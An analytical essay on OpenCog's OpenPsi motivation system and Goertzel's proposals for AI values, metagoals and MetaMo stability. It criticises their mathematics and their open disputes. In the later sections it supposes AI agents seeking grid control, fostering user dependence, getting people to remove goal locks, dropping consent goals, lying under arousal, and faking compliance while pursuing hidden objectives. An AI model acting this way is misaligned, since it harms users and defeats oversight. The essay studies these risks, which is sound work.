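OpenCog's developers connected the system to a small humanoid robot called Nao in 2009 and 2010, in what Goertzel calls an extremely simplistic way. By 2016 they had a prototype that combined speech with movement. *World Models* (2016) describes the prototype's model of its surroundings as "quite shallow". The model consisted of a list of the faces in view of the camera, with their positions. OpenPsi grouped the rules by goal, so a change in the importance of the goals could change which rules it used. It applied only one rule at a time. Separate programs, which the developers used mainly for PLN, could find a sequence of rules that led from one situation to another.

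The best-known robot to use this work was Sophia, a humanoid from Hanson Robotics in Hong Kong. In *Loving AI* (2017), Goertzel, Mossbridge and colleagues gave Sophia a new model of motivation and emotion based on OpenCog, along with ChatScript, a system for writing dialogue. Ten people each spent 10 to 15 minutes with Sophia, which led them through conversation, meditation and relaxation exercises. Afterwards, on average, they reported more loving feelings and a better mood, and their heart rates were lower.

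This pilot gives almost no evidence about OpenPsi. It had no control group, and fifteen minutes of meditation might slow anyone's heart even without a robot. The team also changed the robot before the last three sessions so that it copied people's blinks. One of those three participants later said he had had a transcendent experience. Sophia had stopped giving him instructions for about eight minutes, apparently because of a software fault, and had sat opposite him with its eyes closed because his were. Eddie Monroe, who led the technical work, suspected that the experience might have been less profound without the malfunction.

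### 200,000 rules

Developers also tried to make OpenPsi hold a conversation. In *OpenPsi review* (2016), Linas Vepstas reported that the chat system had almost 200,000 rules and that evaluating them took 15 minutes on his laptop, which he called underpowered. At that rate, about 4.5 milliseconds per rule, the laptop could check only about 220 rules in a second. To reply that quickly, the system would have to rule out about 99.9% of its rules in advance.

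Nil Geisweiller, who worked on PLN, asked whether this wasn't ECAN's job, since OpenPsi would need to consider only the rules in the attentional focus. Vepstas asked how ECAN could possibly pick the right rules out of 200,000. He gave the example of a rule that applies when someone says "I am an astronaut" and the topic is astronauts. Its action is to ask what missions the person has been on.

The words that rules contain could help ECAN choose among them. Suppose the Atoms for "astronaut" and "am" each have 40 units of STI to spread equally among the rules that contain them. If 10 rules contain "astronaut" and 20,000 contain "am," each rule with "astronaut" gets 4 units from that word, while each rule with "am" gets 0.002. Because ECAN divides a fixed amount, rare words would strongly favor a few rules. This requires links from the words to the rules, and spreading importance across 20,000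 links takes time.

An ordinary index does the same job more directly. OpenCog already had one, the DualLink, which could take a sentence and find the rules whose patterns matched it. Vepstas wanted to extend this beyond the current sentence to other context, such as the topic. Goertzel suggested checking the rarest condition first, just as a search for documents about "Belayneh Hong Kong software" should start with "Belayneh." Neither proposal requires an artificial currency. ECAN might do better when a relevant rule shares no words with the sentence, for example when the rule contains "astronaut" but the person mentions only the space shuttle, though nobody in the discussion had tested that.

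OpenPsi's needs don't help the robot choose a reply either. The astronaut rule serves the "AIML chat subsystem goal," named after a language for writing chatbots. The other chat rules probably serve the same goal. If so, they all receive the same urge, which can make the robot more likely to talk but doesn't favor any one reply.

### Was the psychology necessary?

In *Can't find psi-run-per-demand and psi-step-per-demand*, CICS-Oleg (2018) reported that some of OpenPsi's examples no longer worked. Vepstas replied that OpenPsi combined a general method for choosing rules that lead to a goal with a model of human psychology, which covers, for instance, what goals a happy person should have. He thought the two should be separate, and he and others had tried to separate them but had not finished. He also called OpenPsi "very naive" as a model of human psychology.

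Amen Belayneh, who maintained the code, replied that he didn't know what there was to untangle, since rule selection was already in one module and the psychological "dynamics" in another. To stop the confusion, he suggested renaming the rule-selection module after goal-oriented action planning, a technique from the games industry. Months later, Vepstas answered that the developers should move the dynamics elsewhere if rule selection could run without them, and that otherwise the two were still tangled. He also said that OpenPsi's concept of emotion was incorrect, and that he knew of no adequate documentation explaining what OpenPsi was or how it worked.

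They were partly arguing about different things, since code can sit in separate modules and still depend on both. But if Belayneh was right, the separation is a problem for the theory. Leung's list of the factors used to choose a rule includes urges but no modulators, not even the selection threshold. A robot that uses only this part of OpenPsi has needs and goals but lacks the mechanism that was supposed to make emotion useful.

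A smaller dispute was about OpenPsi's documentation, which said that if two rules had the same action but different goals, the action should achieve both goals, whichever rule had led to it. In *OpenPsi assumption of context-free goal fulfilment seems incorrect* (2019), ferrouswheel objected that the same action can have very different effects in different contexts. This is surely right. Driving to a charger in a busy lobby might satisfy a robot's needs for both energy and company, but at night it would satisfy only the need for energy. The psi-rule includes a context for this reason. A reply in the discussion again called OpenPsi "a mashup of two unrelated things."

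### Rules that PLN could not read

The planned cooperation with PLN also depended on how OpenPsi stored its rules. OpenPsi put each rule's context and action together in an AndLink, whose members have no order, so other programs reading the rule in the AtomSpace could not directly distinguish the context from the action. OpenPsi could, because it kept its own index outside the AtomSpace. Vepstas complained about the format in 2016, and ferrouswheel encountered the same problem in 2019.

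This mattered because it left essential knowledge in a private list instead of the shared store. One proposed fix was to use an ordered list. Geisweiller objected that a rule had to make logical sense for PLN to reason about it, and that such reasoning might eventually allow some planning. He preferred to mark the action with a "do" operator like the one in Judea Pearl's work on causation. That would distinguish the robot observing that the door is open from the robot opening it.

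Variables caused another problem. A useful rule might be "if X is in front of you, greet X," which requires the robot to remember who X was when it acts. But OpenPsi checked the context and triggered the action in two separate steps, so the value of X did not pass automatically from one to the other. ferrouswheel called this a "somewhat severe limitation." Developers trying to use the system could not agree on what it did with variables, though Leung thought special code kept the values for later use and Belayneh confirmed that OpenPsi stored them in a cache.

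Actions with several steps were also awkward. Vepstas wanted the robot to respond to a kind remark by raising its arm, waving and saying "you're welcome." It could speak while it moved, but it had to raise its arm before it waved, so he thought the whole response had to be a single rule. He also asked whether a robot should wave hello while brandishing a knife. A system that scores each rule by itself will not detect when two otherwise harmless actions are alarming in combination.

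The 2013 design addressed this with an "ExecutionManager" that was to reason about which actions could run together without interfering, such as stacking blocks while glancing at Bob for approval. Geisweiller likewise said in 2016 that PLN could use knowledge about knives to estimate the chance of something bad happening. But he added that "we're not there yet," because the part of PLN that reasons backward from a question was unfinished. OpenCog also had no rules for reasoning about time, which a robot needs to judge whether a context will still hold when it acts.

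In 2019 Geisweiller pointed to a more advanced method of choosing actions in OpenCog's general rule engine, which PLN also used. The engine used Thompson sampling, which usually favors options that have worked well but sometimes tries uncertain ones in case they are better. ferrouswheel agreed that running OpenPsi on this engine would be great, but thought the change might be too big for the project at hand.

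## What the motivation systems imply about an AI's values

OpenPsi's system of needs and targets determines how an agent chooses actions, and it also implies a view about value. On this view, an agent does well when all of its needs are close to their targets, rather than when any one quantity is as large as possible.

Anna Mikeda and Goertzel apply this view to chatbots in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, published in June 2026. Their agent has a need to nurture the people it talks to, but it should not try to "maximize nurturing forever." They compare the agent to an organism that keeps its temperature within a healthy range.

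An agent with a target can still demand a lot. One that wants its battery to stay charged for the next century might want spare chargers, guards and control of the power grid. An agent might also meet a need in a harmful way, such as satisfying its need for affiliation by making a lonely user dependent on it.

The 2026 formula for urges also captures only half of the idea. It is

urge = ω × φ(t − n),

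where ω is the need's importance, t is its target, and φ is a function that rises with the gap. The paper calls n a deficit, but the formula makes sense only if n is the need's current level. Suppose the target for affiliation is 0.6 and the level is 0.9. Bach's rule, |v − c|, gives an urge of 0.3 to correct the excess. Here the gap is −0.3, so the urge is weaker than it would be at the target. The agent stops seeking more closeness, but nothing pushes it to give the user some space.

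The mechanism also does not determine which needs an agent should have. Mikeda and Goertzel describe two agents with the same machinery. CompanionAgent, which guides people through meditation, puts more weight on nurturing and on the quality of its relationship with the user, while ResearchAgent puts more weight on competence, curiosity and reducing uncertainty. The designer chooses these weights. In an essay written before OpenCog, Goertzel listed the values he wanted a future AGI to have and explained that by "positive" he meant "in accordance with Ben Goertzel's value system." He acknowledged that many people he respected had somewhat different values.

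### Keeping an identity and outgrowing it

Even well-chosen needs may not last if the system can rewrite itself. Goertzel's approach to this problem draws on David Weinbaum, also known as Weaver, whose doctoral thesis describes intelligence in terms of two drives. Individuation is the drive to survive and keep one's identity and boundaries. Self-transcendence is the drive to grow into something one's earlier self could not have understood.

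In *Open-Ended Motivations*, a 2021 blog post, Goertzel gives an AI the core goal of pursuing both drives and a second goal of enabling all other systems to pursue them too. He accepts that the core goal is contradictory, because only a strong individual can carry out a radical change, but the change may leave little of that individual. He therefore suggests reasoning about it with paraconsistent logic, which can treat a statement such as "future me is the same as past me" as both true and false.

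In many AI systems, the programmers fix the reward function in advance, but OpenCog can store its reward function as knowledge and revise it like any other knowledge. This means it can change the needs its designers initially chose.

Goertzel thinks that the two drives rule out the "paperclip maximizer," a hypothetical superintelligence that turns the whole universe into paperclips, because such a system would destroy itself without growing into anything. He concedes that it might still be possible to build one, but would call it "a rogue physical process analogous to an atom bomb" instead of a general intelligence. Classifying it this way would not make it less dangerous. An AI could also preserve itself and grow at everyone else's expense. Only the second goal protects other people, and it doesn't specify how to weigh a person's growth against a machine's.

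### Goals about changing goals

In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) looks for a way to make an AI's goals last. He doubts that programmers can do this by locking the goals in place, because the parts of the system that can change may find ways around the parts that can't. The system could also get people to remove the lock by asking, bribing or negotiating with them. Using other AIs as guards only helps if the guards have the right motives. He instead proposes giving the system metagoals, which are goals about how its other goals should change.

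One kind aims at stability by making each change in the goals smaller than the one before:

d(G(t + N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t − N)).

Here G(t) stands for the system's goals at time t, N is a time interval, d measures the distance between two sets of goals, and c is below 1. If c is 0.5 and the first change is 0.2, the later changes must be below 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, so they total less than 0.2. If c is 0.9, with the same first change, the later changes could total almost 1.8.

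Goertzel expects a small, steady "tremor," like that of a damped oscillator that receives random kicks, because new events will keep disturbing the system. But an oscillator also has a spring that pulls it back to its resting position, whereas this metagoal only damps the changes. It compares each change with the last one, not the current goals with the original ones, so a hundred changes of 0.01 in the same direction would move the goals by 1.0.

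The argument that the system will reach a stable equilibrium has a deeper problem. It relies on the contraction mapping theorem, which applies only if any two starting states move closer together. Smaller and smaller changes within each system don't guarantee this. For example, two systems that never change their goals stay as far apart as they began. If the theorem did apply, every system would end up in the same equilibrium whatever goals its designers had given it, which would be unwelcome to anyone who wants an AI to keep its original goals.

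The other kind of metagoal lets goals keep changing but limits how fast. In one version, the change over each interval can't exceed a fixed amount, k. Goertzel supports this version with Schauder's theorem, which guarantees a fixed point for a continuous process that stays within a suitably bounded space. The theorem doesn't require states to move closer together, but it also doesn't provide a simple method for finding a fixed point. The system would have to search among possible changes to itself, perhaps by running simulations. Goertzel sees a useful side effect, since a system that must predict its own behavior has a reason to remain simple enough to understand.

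Limiting how fast an AI's goals can change doesn't limit how far they can change over time. If the limit, k, is 0.01 per day, the goals can still move by 3.65 in a year. Some changes also can't be made gradually. In *Evolving Deeply Ethical and Joyously Conscious AGI systems*, Goertzel imagines Nexus-5, an AI that guides the global economy and must decide whether to upgrade its own intelligence. The upgrade carries a 2% risk of destabilizing it, waiting exposes it to a similar risk from terrorists, and it can't upgrade in stages. If the upgrade might change its goals faster than k allows, Nexus-5 must either give up the upgrade or risk breaking the limit.

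The 2024 paper lists seven ways in which the argument for stable goals could fail, including rare catastrophes and a system that gradually works around its metagoal. For values, the most serious is a poor measure of the distance between goals. "Protect people" and "protect people who obey" differ by only two words, so a measure based on wording would rate a disastrous change as small. Goertzel also considers letting the system revise the measure itself, using the old measure to check how far the new one has moved, but a flaw in the old measure could then lead the system to accept a bad replacement.

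He ultimately favors a mixture of metagoals. The system would keep its goals stable or change them slowly when it could, but change them faster if they remained badly unmet. If neither approach seemed compatible with its survival or growth, it could turn to "more adventurous self-modification." This loosens the limits on changing goals just when the system is under the most pressure. For example, an AI that is supposed to get people's consent before acting might drop that goal after enough refusals.

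Goertzel presents metagoals as a way to improve the odds, and writes that "it would be foolish to think we could control or strongly constrain" such systems. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), Goertzel and Pitt also thought a guarantee was probably impossible.

### MetaMo's stability condition

MetaMo, a framework that Ruiting Lian and Goertzel presented in 2025, uses similar mathematics to treat goals and modulators as a single state. The system updates this state by appraising its situation and then making a decision. Individuation and self-transcendence sit above the ordinary goals as "overgoals." Individuation makes the system more cautious, and self-transcendence makes it more exploratory.

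If F is the whole update and x and y are two possible states, MetaMo requires that

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y) + ε, with c < 1.

Suppose that c is 0.8 and ε is 0.05, and that two copies of an agent start 1.0 apart. After one update they are at most 0.85 apart, then 0.73, then 0.634. This bound approaches ε / (1 − c), or 0.25. Two copies that start 0.1 apart could drift further apart, but never more than 0.25 apart. So one insult or misunderstanding should not completely change an agent's motives.

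An agent can meet the condition whether or not its motives are good. Suppose that each update moves the agent halfway from its current state to some fixed state, z. The gap between any two copies then halves with each update, so the condition holds with c at 0.5 and ε at 0. This is true whether z is a state of concern for other people or of contempt for them. In the second case, the updates would make even a kind agent more contemptuous.

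In the 2026 design, a "governor" is supposed to apply MetaMo's limits by moving the agent only part of the way to its proposed new state:

new state = (1 − α) × old state + α × proposed state.

Strong individuation lowers α and strong self-transcendence raises it. If α is 0.06, the agent moves 6% of the way toward the proposed update. A low α slows change but doesn't by itself satisfy the stability condition. If the full update would double the difference between two copies, taking 6% of it still increases the difference by 6% each time.

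Hyperon's developers have a version of the framework called MeTTaMo. Their notice, *About MeTTaMo (Motivational framework)*, lists its aims as stability, adaptability and ethical alignment. The notice links to the code and documentation but includes no test results. The stability condition addresses stability and the overgoals address adaptability, but ethical alignment depends on which goals people give the system.

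### An agent that talks

Mikeda and Goertzel replace most of OpenPsi's bodily needs with needs that suit a conversation. These include competence, reducing uncertainty, affiliation, nurturing, aesthetic coherence and legitimacy (staying within ethical and safety limits). CompanionAgent goes through ten stages in each cycle, which the paper illustrates with a student who is in distress when the session begins.

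The agent first reads the situation and estimates its needs. The pressure to nurture the student and to be competent rises sharply. These needs set its modulators, including high arousal and close attention to the student. The agent labels this combination "concern" before it uses PLN, its memory and a large language model to interpret what is happening and list possible actions. The actions are general types, such as empathizing, guiding the student's breathing or staying silent, and the agent writes the words later. It chooses to empathize and then guide the student's breathing. When the student responds well, the agent becomes more likely to do the same in similar situations, and the governor updates its state.

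The agent learns from its own estimates of how its needs have changed. If a student says "I feel better" just to end the session, the agent may record a success.

To score an action, the agent calculates a term for each goal and adds the terms together. Each term combines "considerations" in favor of the action, which the formula averages by multiplying them and taking a root, with objections:

score = sum over goals of [weight × (product of considerations)^(1/p) × product of (1 − objection)],

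where p is the number of considerations. With considerations of 0.9 and 0.4, the average is √0.36, or 0.6. An ordinary average would be 0.65, so this method is harder on an action with one weak point. An objection of 0.9 then multiplies the result by 0.1 and leaves 0.06.

Mikeda and Goertzel say this gives strong objections "veto-like force," especially when they concern legitimacy or safety. But an objection reduces only the term it appears in. Suppose legitimacy and nurturing both have a weight of 1, and CompanionAgent can either comfort the student with a lie or give an honest but less soothing reply.

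| Action | Legitimacy | Nurturing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie, with the objection under legitimacy only | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Lie, with the objection under both goals | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Honest reply | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The agent lies unless someone has also entered the objection under nurturing. To act as a veto, the objection would have to appear under every goal or multiply the whole score. The paper also doesn't define the weights. If they don't fall as needs are met, the agent will keep choosing actions for needs it has already satisfied, which defeats the purpose of having targets.

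The score comes from the agent's slower, more careful method of deciding. The agent blends this with a faster method that responds to its most pressing need with little deliberation. The fast method's share rises with urgency and arousal and falls when the situation calls for careful thought. Suppose urgency is 0.8, arousal is 0.7 and the need for careful thought is 0.5, all with coefficients of 1. The fast method's share is then about 73%. If it gives the lie a weight of 0.8 and the honest reply 0.2, the agent chooses the lie by 0.58 to 0.42, even if the careful method gives the lie a weight of 0. With arousal at zero, the agent chooses the honest reply by 0.54 to 0.46.

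The agent's needs are the same in both cases, but its level of arousal determines whether it lies. This complicates the claim that modulators change how an agent acts but not what it wants. Whether the agent lies matters more to the student than whether its goals have changed.

Mikeda and Goertzel don't present the design as a complete implementation or a validated theory. They have yet to connect the scoring rule fully to MetaMo's stability guarantee, and they describe the representation of values and legitimacy as "underformalized." They also worry that a system could learn to simulate compliance while pursuing a hidden objective. To address this, they propose keeping inspectable records of the system's motivational states and actions. These records would help explain a bad choice, but they might not reveal an objective that had developed inside the language model, which suggests the actions.

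### Human-like drives and friendly values

Goertzel has long argued that an AI with a human-like mind and a good upbringing would probably share human values. He defended this view in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute. Goertzel recalled that Anna Salamon, a guest lecturer in his class, had argued that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans. He had replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He planned to give a roughly human-like mind friendly-looking goals, raise it in a caring way and make it part of society.

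That answers the argument about random minds well, but Muehlhauser had another objection. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), he argued that what humans want is "complex and fragile" and that we remain confused about what it is, so a superhuman AI would almost certainly pursue something else. That same year, he and Helm drew on moral philosophy, psychology and neuroeconomics in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* to argue that human values are hard to specify. The 2026 design still has this difficulty. It includes a need for legitimacy, but someone has to work out what counts as legitimate.

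In the comments on the first part of the dialogue, one reader wrote that an AI could be a person without having human values. Another replied that a mind built on human-like principles would probably turn out human-like unless something went wrong. But people with much the same basic needs can be kind or cruel, so sharing human drives would make an AI easier to understand without determining which it would be.

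Goertzel and Muehlhauser also disagreed about whether intelligence limits an agent's goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Goertzel proposed an "Interdependency Thesis", which holds that intelligence and goals are closely related in practice. He thought a superintelligence would probably abandon a goal as stupid as calculating the digits of pi or turning the universe into images of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser replied that an intelligent agent has a reason to preserve its goals, since it is less likely to achieve them if it stops wanting to.

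Goertzel's case for friendliness requires intelligence to favor kind goals, not just interesting ones. He may be right that some combinations of intelligence and goals are unlikely, but an AI that lost interest in computing pi might take up a much richer project that was equally indifferent to people. And if experience can wear away a stupid goal, it might also wear away a benevolent one, which is the problem his metagoals are meant to address.

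Neither side could prove its strongest claim. Muehlhauser agreed that nobody had published, at least to his satisfaction, a clear, formal argument that an AGI built without a rigorous theory of friendliness would almost certainly destroy humanity. Goertzel had a strong intuition that OpenCog would be benevolent if people raised it well, but said he could rationally defend only the claim that it "might turn out benevolent if raised properly."

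Goertzel later developed this intuition into two theses in *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* (2016). The first is that an AGI will probably adopt human values genuinely if it learns them through interaction as its intelligence grows toward the human level. The second is that if it then repeatedly modifies itself, it will end up with roughly the same values as humans who increase their own intelligence. The second thesis is reassuring only to someone who would welcome those values. Goertzel applied both theses to OpenCog in *Getting Human-Like Values into Advanced OpenCog AGIs* (2015), but he could not test them on the system because it was only partly built.

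In his essay about Nexus-5, Goertzel tries to base an AI's ethics on how its motives fit together. He adds a second pair of motives, acceptance and compassion, to individuation and self-transcendence, and has the system prefer actions consistent with all four. He expects such an AI not to want to manipulate people, because manipulation would conflict with acceptance. He calls the work early-stage and has run only toy simulations. But an AI built around dominance and loyalty could have motives that fit together just as well, so harmony alone doesn't make an AI kind. The concern for others in Goertzel's version comes from his choice to include compassion.
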